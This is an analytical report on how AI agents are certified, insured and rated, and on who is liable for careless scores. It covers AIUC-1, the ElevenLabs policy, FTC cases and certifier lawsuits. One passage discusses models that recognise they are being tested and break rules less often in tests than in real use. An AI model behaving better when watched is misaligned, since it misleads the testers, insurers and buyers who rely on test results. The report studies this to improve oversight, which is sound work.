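AIUC-1 is a list of requirements for companies that build or run AI agents. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC included the text of that version with its *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

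| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope replies |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

Most of the requirements call for safeguards, policies or records. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, covering resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the customer defines, hallucinations and tool calls.

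AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company running the agent has to show that it can use only approved tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that the software records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. The final report lists the criteria for passing, the faults found and the repairs. This is much closer to what a buyer needs than The Pitstop's scan or Collibra's documentation score, because the tester tries to make the agent misbehave and observes what it does.

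AIUC and Mnemom also prefer different evidence. AIUC advises regulators to rely on records of what an agent did and to treat the reasoning a model writes as an unverified explanation.

Some safeguards a buyer might expect are optional. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a certified refund agent may be able to issue refunds without anyone approving them. Flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to stop the agent are also optional.

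None of the six testing requirements sets a pass mark. An agent that fails 1% of attack tests and one that fails 5% could both be certified if their reports used different criteria, so a buyer should ask to see the criteria.

### Who does what

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and the auditor | The company seeking the certificate |
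| Find gaps before the audit and help close them | AIUC |
| Audit policies, records and safeguards once a year | An accredited auditor |
| Test the agent every quarter | AIUC |
| Review the results and issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC, with outside insurers |

Schellman, an audit firm, describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team does the first gap assessment and then works with the company on the gaps. AIUC therefore helps a company prepare for tests that AIUC itself will run. This help can make agents safer, but it also gives AIUC a stake in the company passing.

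Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor on 3 February. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation on 13 May. Sensiba lists three more firms (BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind) and explains that provisional accreditation means a supervised first audit is under way. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

BSI, the British standards body, carries out only the Operational Controls Audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. BSI's marketing suggests a larger role, as *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers companies "the AIUC Certification from BSI". BSI also advertises accreditation from three national bodies, but that accreditation is for ISO 42001, a standard for how a company manages AI. Sensiba's list of auditors doesn't include BSI, possibly because the list is older.

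Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC launched a joint offering in October 2026 with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews. A buyer would get evidence about both the company's general security and the agent.

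### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes artificial voices and sells a platform that businesses use to build voice agents for support, sales and scheduling. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its customers run more than three million agents on the platform, and ElevenLabs says these can now be insured "just like any other employee".

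ElevenLabs says that 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories preceded its insurance policy. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the tests simulated attacks and failures modelled on documented incidents, and ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" offered the cover because of the results.

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, names two losses the policy covers: data leaks and financial loss caused by hallucinations. Kvist had earlier given Fortune similar examples, including a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that gives the wrong tax information.

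A buyer has to read the policy to know how much this cover is worth. Suppose a hotel's voice agent promises 1,000 guests a discount of $200 that doesn't exist, and the hotel honours it. The loss is $200,000. A policy that pays only when a guest sues would pay nothing. A policy that covers the hotel's own losses, with a $50,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, would pay $100,000. The hotel would also need to know whether it can claim directly or depends on ElevenLabs to do so. FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* describes the cover as a way for businesses to insure what their agents do, which leaves it unclear who holds the policy. Neely advises company directors to ask who underwrites their AI vendors and what the exclusions are.

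It is also unclear how far tests of ElevenLabs' platform apply to a customer's agent, because the hotel writes its own instructions and connects its own booking system. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured, and the same seems true here. ElevenLabs could reply that its customers share the same safeguards, and that an insurer only needs to predict losses across all of them. That is a good reason for an insurer to sell the policy, but the hotel needs to know how its own agent will behave.

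Later certificate holders mostly come from accounting and finance. KPMG describes itself as the first Big Four firm with an AIUC-1-certified AI capability. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, is also certified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine followed in November as the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". ElevenLabs is the first voice AI company to be certified, so at least three of the four are the first in a category.

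### Whether losses would keep AIUC strict

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that one company, AIUC, writes the test, runs it and decides the result, and earns more if more agents pass. Zeltser, a security executive, makes this objection in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and credits Zack Korman with the argument that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with issuer-pays credit ratings.

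AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. If so, AIUC has a reason to be strict that TRUSTe never had, though the strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays.

Suppose that lax certification brings AIUC an extra $50,000 in fees and commissions, and adds $200,000 to the expected claims. If AIUC bears a share s of the claims, then

gain from being lax = $50,000 − s × $200,000

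| AIUC's share of claims | Its extra claims | Its gain from being lax |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| 25% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $50,000 |

Strict certification is more profitable for AIUC only if AIUC bears more than 25% of the claims. These figures are invented. If lax certification added $1 million in claims instead, a share of just over 5% would be enough.

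AIUC's statements about the actual share suggest that outside insurers bear a good part of the losses. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and that AIUC works with existing insurers. This makes sense for a company of AIUC's size, since a single $10 million claim would use up two thirds of the $15 million it had raised by then. A buyer who wants to rely on the founders' reply should ask AIUC for the percentage.

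AIUC could have a financial stake in keeping claims low even if it doesn't pay them itself. Companies that design policies for other insurers usually earn a commission, and some also get a bonus when claims are low. If AIUC's bonus were 20% of the profit on its policies, an extra $200,000 in claims would cost it up to $40,000, which is still less than the $50,000 it would gain in this example.

The founders could reply more convincingly that the outside insurers will keep AIUC strict. These insurers lose money if AIUC certifies bad agents, they understand risk better than most software buyers, and they can stop backing its policies. Suppose their backing is worth $3 million to AIUC. If lax certification raises the chance of losing that backing by two percentage points, the expected cost is $60,000, enough to make strict certification more profitable even if AIUC bears no losses itself.

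Insurers may need years to notice that large claims are more common than they expected. If one insured company in 100 has a large claim each year, an insurer with 50 policies has about a 60% chance of seeing none in the first year. If the true rate were three times as high, that chance would still be about 22%. Some claims, such as lawsuits over leaked data, also arrive long after AIUC has collected its fee.

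The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy covers. AIUC-1 requires companies to guard against catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons, but a policy for hallucinations and data leaks gives AIUC little reason to enforce that requirement strictly. Neely repeats a warning that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. If the policy's limit were $5 million, the insurers would pay that amount and others would bear the remaining $195 million. If a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, AIUC can't lose money on a policy for that company.

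A flaw in a widely used base model could cause many claims at once. If AIUC had 50 policies with limits of $1 million each, and a flaw led to full claims on 20 of them, the claims would total $20 million. AIUC couldn't pay a large share of that, even if its contracts required it to. It seems aware of the general problem, since it asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage tracking of how many institutions depend on the same model. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers, which would include companies like AIUC, could create "correlated false confidence".

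Insurers can also profit from bad risks if they charge enough for them, as they do with dangerous drivers. AIUC told Fortune that its prices would reflect how safe an agent is. If the same cover cost $5,000 a year for one certified refund agent and $25,000 for another, a buyer would learn more from the prices than from the certificates. Neely makes a similar point, writing that "The premium becomes the audit". Early prices are mostly educated guesses because there are so few years of claims. But publishing them would give buyers an estimate of losses from someone who pays if it is too low, which no trust score in the earlier sections provides.

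AIUC could reduce one of the conflicts without giving up any business. It accredits the auditors and issues the certificate, so it could assign an auditor to each company at random. In Gujarat, audits improved after a reform that stopped plants from choosing their auditors and made other changes. AIUC could also let one of its insurers repeat a sample of the tests.

### What 5,835 tests can establish

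A buyer can't tell from the impressive number of tests how many the agents failed. If the tests were spread evenly, each of the 14 categories had about 417. We could be 95% confident that an agent that passed all 417 would fail fewer than 0.7% of similar tests. That would be good evidence about a fixed set of attacks, but not an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes at work, because most customers aren't attackers and ordinary requests can fail in ways that nobody wrote a test for.

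A buyer also has to know which agent AIUC tested. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. Sensiba settles this with the client at the start of its audits. Schellman says that companies typically begin with their riskiest agents, which is sensible, but a company could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that pays refunds. KPMG's certified "AI capability" also covers only part of what KPMG does with AI. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. After a loss, the customer and the insurer also need this information to agree on whether the policy covers the agent that failed.

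The agent can change between quarterly tests, and on average a change goes untested for about six and a half weeks. If a refund agent handles 100 refunds a day and an update doubles the share it sends to the wrong people from 2% to 4%, it will misdirect about 90 more refunds in that time. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

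Even the next round of tests could easily miss the change. If ordinary refunds were one category with 417 tests each quarter, comparing the two quarters would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. The tests are much better at detecting large changes, such as a new model being vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted.

AIUC-1 does require companies to test their own agents before major changes and to have someone approve the changes. These include changing the base model or materially changing the instructions. For other changes, the standard gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of what should need approval. If a company applied that threshold to the share of correct refunds, a drop from 98% to 96% wouldn't need approval.

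AIUC gives regulators stricter advice, listing many changes that should lead to a targeted reassessment, including a new model version, new tools, new permissions, a larger scale and a different group of customers. Requiring these reassessments as a condition of the certificate would fix much of this problem.

Test results also become less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. Models sometimes output text during an evaluation saying that it may be a test. This doesn't prove that detecting a test makes them behave better, but it makes a low failure rate weaker evidence that an agent is safe.

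Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and breaks a rule in only 0.2% of those, but breaks it in 2% of real cases and of tests it doesn't recognise. It would then break the rule in 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56% of all tests, less than a third of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make people more confident in this figure without correcting it.

Scripted attacks are probably easier for an agent to recognise as tests than ordinary work is. A tester could instead replay real customer requests or check a random sample of live refunds. Insurance also helps, because a customer who has lost money can make a claim however well the agent behaves in tests.

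### How other insurers treat AI

A company's older insurance policy may cover some of its agents' mistakes because it doesn't mention AI. Insurers have started to remove this uncertainty. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has offered optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts this exclusion will need to buy that cover elsewhere.

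Other insurers now explicitly include AI in their policies, which they call affirmative cover. Recamara (2026) reports in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* that the insurer CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September, as part of a rollout announced in June. Such cover deals with a particular kind of legal claim and is not evidence that any particular agent is safe.

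Munich Re and Armilla base their insurance on measured performance. Munich Re has insured AI developers' performance guarantees since 2018. It estimates a model's error rate from test data and pays if the model does worse than an agreed threshold. Armilla launched liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for claims over AI products that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment.

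The developer of a refund agent could guarantee that at least 97% of refunds go to the right customer, and insure that guarantee. If the agent sent 600 of 10,000 refunds to the wrong people, it would exceed the 300 errors allowed by another 300, and the insurer would pay an agreed amount for each error over the limit. Unlike an AIUC-1 certificate, this guarantee gives the buyer an insured maximum failure rate.

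This kind of guarantee works best for mistakes that are frequent and easy to count. An agent could send 99% of refunds to the right customer and still leak the whole customer database once, and a guarantee about refunds would not cover the leak. AIUC's attack tests are better suited to that kind of risk, so a company with a lot of customer data might reasonably want both.

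## Who is legally answerable for a false or careless score

Most trust scores come without insurance, so anyone who loses money by relying on one has to use the law to recover it. Suppose a shop chooses a refund agent because a rater gave it 95 out of 100. The rater states on its website that agents scoring above 90 are "safe with customer data". The developer paid $5,000 for the rating and shows the badge on its sales page. A stranger then tricks the agent into sending out the records of 20,000 customers, which costs the shop $400,000. The shop later learns that the rater had checked only the agent's settings.

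In the US, a regulator would have the easiest case against this rater, because it wouldn't have to prove that anyone relied on the score or lost money. The shop would have a harder case, and its customers would probably get nothing from the rater.

### Evidence has to come before the claim

US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC explained the rule in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC may choose not to sue. How much evidence the company needs depends on things like the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an ad mentions tests, the company must have at least the evidence it advertises.

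Claims about safety features must meet a higher standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence from qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. It also lists misrepresenting the level or type of evidence as a separate offence.

The rater could truthfully advertise that the agent passed 95% of its settings checks, since the scan results prove it. Calling the agent "safe with customer data" requires evidence about how often agents with that score leak data, which a settings scan doesn't provide. A claim to uncover hidden values, like The Pitstop's, would probably also need its own evidence.

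It is less clear what a rater claims by publishing a score of 95 on its own. The FTC also holds companies to what their ads reasonably imply, and a shop could reasonably take a "trust score" of 95 to mean that the agent behaves well, even if the rater says the score is just a total of checks. The developer can't avoid responsibility simply by citing the rater, either. Under FTC policy, approval from an industry's own self-regulation group doesn't automatically protect an advertiser, and a paid badge is unlikely to offer more protection.

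### Workado's 98.3%

The FTC's case against Workado closely resembles a case against a rater that makes an unsupported accuracy claim. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised that it was 98.3% accurate and was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleged that Workado hadn't built or trained the underlying model, or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

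The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. On other text, the best accuracy they measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. The students had published these results online, so Workado could have read them before it advertised.

When the FTC announced the case, its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, was too harsh in saying that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI texts come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool got 95.8% of the human texts right, while a coin toss would get half. But someone using the tool to catch AI-written marketing copy would still miss almost half of it, so the advertised figure was badly misleading.

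Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by 3 votes to 0. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the draft order would last 20 years and would require Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Under a similar rule for raters, the shop would have seen before it bought the agent that the score of 95 was based on settings.

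None of these terms requires Workado to pay anything. A rater that earned $500,000 from a false claim could settle on the same terms and keep the money, so the main deterrents would be bad publicity and the penalties for breaking the order later.

Companies that rate agents could easily make the same mistake. A rater might test its LLM judge on chatbot answers and then advertise the same accuracy for judging how agents handle refunds, or cite a base model's safety results as evidence that an agent built on it is safe.

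### What the FTC pursues now

The FTC has become less willing to act against AI tools over how others might misuse them, but it still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach". In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It reasoned that the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or had reason to know its users would. In April the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position before Congress and promised to keep protecting Americans from deceptive AI claims (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

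The FTC also acts on exaggerated AI claims made to businesses, so it doesn't matter much that the shop is one. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims since 2024, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to businesses.

In the most recent of those, Cox Media Group told small businesses that an AI tool could target ads using conversations it heard through phones and other devices. According to the FTC, the company and two smaller firms collected no voice data and were reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) finalised orders on 27 August requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total. DLA Piper notes that the FTC planned to use the money to compensate customers. Without a settlement, the agency would have had to win an administrative case and then sue in federal court to get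 any money. The shop in the example therefore shouldn't count on a refund from the regulator.

The two smaller firms had also written the sales material that Cox used. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) compares this with Rytr and distinguishes selling a tool that others may misuse from writing the false claims for them. If the rater gave the developer a badge reading "safe with customer data", the rater could be answerable for the developer's ads as well as its own. If the rater supplied an accurate scan report and the developer invented the slogan, the developer alone would probably be responsible.

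Fine print is unlikely to protect the rater from liability. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on deception by companies that market AI systems. As DiResta describes it, a company doesn't necessarily break the law when its system produces a wrong output, but it can break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are. A company can change what customers expect by disclosing a limit, but only if the disclosure is clear and conspicuous. By the same reasoning, a sentence deep in the rater's terms wouldn't correct the claim on its home page.

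The FTC's interest in AI safety extends beyond advertising cases. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean either company broke the law.

### Advertising rules in the UK and the EU

The UK's advertising code is similar to the American rule. Companies must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, including in ads aimed at businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority can have a misleading ad withdrawn but can't fine the advertiser. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but that power wouldn't cover a claim made only to shops.

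The EU has one directive on misleading advertising to businesses and another on unfair practices toward consumers. Under both, a court or authority can require the advertiser to produce evidence for its claim, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or too weak. The consumer directive also bans displaying a quality mark without permission, but that ban wouldn't apply here because the rater issued the badge.

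### What the shop can recover

The shop has no contract with the rater, because the developer paid for the rating. The shop could sue the developer if the sales contract promised a secure agent, and the developer could then try to recover the money from the rater. If the rater's terms limit its liability to the fee, the developer can recover at most $5,000, or 1.25% of the shop's loss. US courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, though many states make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence. In England, a limit in a company's standard terms has to be reasonable.

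Without a contract, the shop's main option would be a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The California Court of Appeal's *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989) defines this as making a false statement that one honestly believes but has no reasonable ground to believe. The shop would also have to show that the rater owed it a duty of care, that it relied on the score, and that this reliance caused its loss. If the shop had already decided to buy the agent before it saw the 95, the claim would fail. Disclaimers can also weaken such a claim. AgentVault states that it doesn't check companies' claims about their legal compliance, so a buyer could hardly argue that it relied on AgentVault having checked them.

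### When a certifier owes a duty to strangers

The classic American case on a paid seal is the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hanberry bought a pair of shoes with the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on a vinyl kitchen floor the same day and suffered severe injuries. Hearst, which published *Good Housekeeping*, had received money for advertising the shoes and for the use of its seal. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

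The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own gain must take ordinary care, even toward buyers who have no contract with it. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court said Hearst could be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact, because it had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge. Hearst promised only a replacement or refund under its seal, but that didn't limit what it might owe for an injury.

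The decision also set limits that would protect a careful rater. The court refused to make Hearst pay for every defective pair of shoes, because a seal implies at most that someone examined a sample. It let Hanberry's claim go ahead but did not find that Hearst had been careless. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal treated Hanberry's case as different and dismissed a claim against a magazine that had only carried an advertisement. A directory that lists agents without endorsing them would probably be safe for the same reason.

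The shop's biggest problem is that the duty in *Hanberry* covers only physical harm. Justia's *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* summarises the case of a shopper who sued American Humane for carelessly certifying chicken. The claim failed because the shopper had paid more for the chicken but suffered no injury. For purely financial losses, California allows such claims only from the person or limited group the certifier meant to guide, and everyone who might buy chicken is far too large a group.

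A shop that relied on a public badge is in much the same position as the chicken buyer. The shop would have a better claim if the rater had written a report for it, knowing that the shop would use the report to decide whether to buy. Buyers can therefore ask the rater to address its report to them before they sign. A free public score, the kind most strangers rely on, may expose the rater to the least liability.

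The 20,000 customers never saw the score, but that doesn't always defeat a legal claim. In July 2011, an auditor working for Primus gave the packing house at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower, a "superior" rating of 96%. About a week later, the first victim of a listeria outbreak ate one of the farm's melons. The National Agricultural Law Center (2013) reports that 33 people died and 147 were hospitalized.

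The estate of Donald Dechow, one of those who died, sued the audit company, Primus. In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana let the claim proceed although Dechow had no contract with Primus. The court relied on a rule that someone who takes on work needed to protect others can owe them a duty of care. Under this rule, the farm's reliance on the audit can be enough.

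A court in Wyoming had reached the opposite conclusion. Bill Marler's *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, a post by lawyers for the victims, counted nine courts that let such claims proceed and three that did not. None of the twelve decided whether the audit was careless.

This rule also covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't help customers whose addresses leaked. It could help patients if a hospital relied on a careless score and its agent then gave out the wrong doses. The owners of Jensen Farms took a different approach and agreed to transfer their own claim against the auditor to the victims. A developer could do the same for the shop's customers, but the claim would still be limited to $5,000, or 25 cents per customer.

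### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

A much larger dispute about a certifier's duty to people who aren't its clients arose in Europe. The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system, which PIP needed to sell the implants in the EU. PIP went into liquidation after regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, and thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV. TÜV replied that its job was to audit the quality system, not to test the implants, and that PIP had deceived its inspectors too.

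A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once the certifier had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2020, in another PIP case, it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

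A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent from September 2006, in a case involving about 2,700 women. One issue was whether TÜV should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

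The rater in the example could adapt TÜV's argument and say that it checked settings and never promised to test behaviour. That would be a good defence if its website hadn't called high-scoring agents safe. The EU ruling also suggests, sensibly, that a rater that learns of a leak should investigate instead of leaving the 95 online. But EU law made TÜV part of a system for protecting patients, while trust scores for agents are mostly voluntary, so courts may be slower to find that a rater owes the public any duty.

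### Credit ratings as opinions

Credit rating agencies in the US have long defended themselves by arguing that their ratings are opinions about the future. Some courts have given published ratings the same free-speech protection as a newspaper's opinions, so a claimant may have to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. But in 2009 a federal court in New York refused to extend that protection to ratings that agencies had given to a select group of investors. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings before the financial crisis.

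The EU gave investors and issuers a specific right to sue in 2013, by adding Article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies.

| | United States | EU, Article 35a |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Intent or recklessness for securities fraud; carelessness can be enough for some claims under state law | Intent or gross negligence |
| What the agency did wrong | Made a false statement, or gave an opinion it didn't hold or had no real basis for | Committed a breach on the regulation's list, which affected the rating |
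| Reliance | Usually required | Investors must have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care |
| Limits set in advance by the agency | Depend on the contract and state law | Valid only if reasonable, proportionate and allowed by national law |

The European right to damages under Article 35a is narrow. An investor has to give accurate and detailed information about a breach inside the agency and show that the breach affected the rating. An agency that followed every rule owes nothing under the article, even if its rating was wrong.

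The article covers only ratings of creditworthiness, so it doesn't apply to a company that rates agents just because the company uses letters such as AAA. If a similar rule applied to agents, the shop would have a fair case for gross negligence, since the rater made a claim about customer data without testing how the agent handled it. The rater could reply that a careful buyer would have read the list of checks before trusting an agent with 20,000 records.

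### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone harmed by a defective agent can claim from its developer without proving carelessness. The maker of a defective component, such as the base model, can be liable too. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The developer is also liable for defects in updates it controls and can't exclude liability by contract.

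The directive would still do little for anyone in the example. Only individuals can claim, so the shop can't. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A customer could have a claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but not if it only leaked their data. The customers would do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which lets them claim compensation for proven losses and distress from a company that mishandled their data. That company is more likely to be the shop or the developer than a rater that looked only at settings.

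The directive mostly doesn't cover raters. It lists the businesses that can be liable, such as manufacturers, importers and some sellers, and certifiers aren't among them. It also doesn't treat information as a product, and a published score is information. The Court of Justice took the same view of the old directive in a 2021 case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction but couldn't claim under the old directive, because the newspaper itself wasn't defective.

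A rater could still be liable as a maker of software. If a developer builds the rater's monitor into an agent to block dangerous actions and the monitor fails, it may count as a defective component. A company that sells both a badge and a blocking tool could therefore face far more liability from the tool. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

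### The case against heavier liability

Raters might stop rating if mistakes became too expensive. This happened briefly in the US in July 2010, when Congress removed a rule that had shielded credit rating agencies from liability for ratings quoted in bond documents. The main agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Sales of some bonds stalled because their documents had to include ratings, and the regulator suspended that requirement within days.

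British judges had a similar worry about ship surveyors. In 1986 a surveyor let a damaged ship, the Nicholas H, continue its voyage after temporary repairs. It sank about a week later, and the cargo owners sued the surveyor's organisation for about $5.7 million. The House of Lords rejected the claim in 1995, partly because extra insurance and lawsuits could distract such organisations from their work on safety at sea.

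The costs could be several times a small rater's income. Suppose it has 200 clients that each pay $5,000 a year, and two of them have a leak like the one in the example. Paying both shops in full would cost $800,000, or $4,000 per client. If each of the 40,000 customers could also claim $100, that would add $4 million, or $20,000 per client. The rater would have to raise its fee from $5,000 to about $29,000, and many developers would go without a rating.

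A rater that stayed in business might also test only what is easy to defend in court. It can check definitively whether a folder is encrypted, but an attack test can miss the one trick that later works. A rater worried about lawsuits could drop its attack tests and sell only a scan of the agent's settings. If the scan were labelled accurately, it wouldn't be misleading, but buyers would know less about how agents behave.

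The strongest of these arguments are against making raters pay for every failure they miss, which *Hanberry* didn't do. A rater can manage liability for careless claims much more easily, because describing its checks accurately costs almost nothing. One possible compromise is legal protection in exchange for verification. A legislature could also make raters pay for careless scores but cap the total for each leak at 20 times the fee, or $100,000 in this example. Two leaks a year would then add $1,000 per client, which most developers could afford. The rater would still lose far more from a careless score than it earned.

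## Accreditation and independent verification of the raters

A lawsuit can make a careless rater pay after a leak, but someone could also check the rater beforehand. In older markets, accreditation bodies do this by formally recognising certifiers as competent and impartial, and they can withdraw that recognition. Governments haven't yet set up an equivalent for companies that score the behaviour of AI agents, though several proposals would do something similar for the largest AI developers.

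### One organisation for each job

Product certification usually divides the work among three organisations. For bicycle helmets, a standards body sets how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. A certifier has sample helmets tested and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, examines the certifier's staff and methods, watches it at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Accreditation bodies also review one another.

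ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for certifiers of products, processes and services. It doesn't allow the person who evaluates a product to also decide whether to certify it, or a certifier to design, sell or consult on the products it certifies. AIUC writes its standard, tests the agents and accredits its own auditors, which are jobs that this system separates.

The helmet maker still pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so a lenient accreditation body could attract more business. EU law deals with this by allowing each member country only one national accreditation body, which can't make a profit or compete with the others. In the US, several accreditation bodies compete.

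A certifier could apply ISO/IEC 17065 to refund agents if it had a standard with a pass mark, such as sending no more than 1% of 1,000 test refunds to the wrong customer. Accreditation shows that a certifier applies its standard properly, but the standard itself can still test the wrong things. For example, a certifier that ran The Pitstop's 27 settings checks without error would learn nothing about how an agent treats customers.

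### What an ISO 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to manage its AI. Auditors check that the company assesses risks, assigns clear responsibilities, chooses controls and explains its choice, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. Certification means that the management system met the standard within a stated scope. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits.

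ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general rules for certifiers who audit management systems with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about AI.

Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for an agent. A company could pass if it decides to tolerate 5% of refunds going to the wrong customer, measures 4% every month, and records that it reviewed the figure. Another company whose agent gets only 0.5% of refunds wrong could fail because it measures nothing. The certificate is therefore some evidence that a company would notice if its agent got worse, but not evidence of how the agent behaves.

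The general rules for these certificates also forbid companies from using the certifier's mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. A vendor that displays an ISO 42001 badge next to an agent's name comes close to breaking this rule. Buyers can check the certificate's scope to see whether it includes the agent they want, since it may cover only one department or product line.

### Official schemes in late 2026

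The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. These include systems that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

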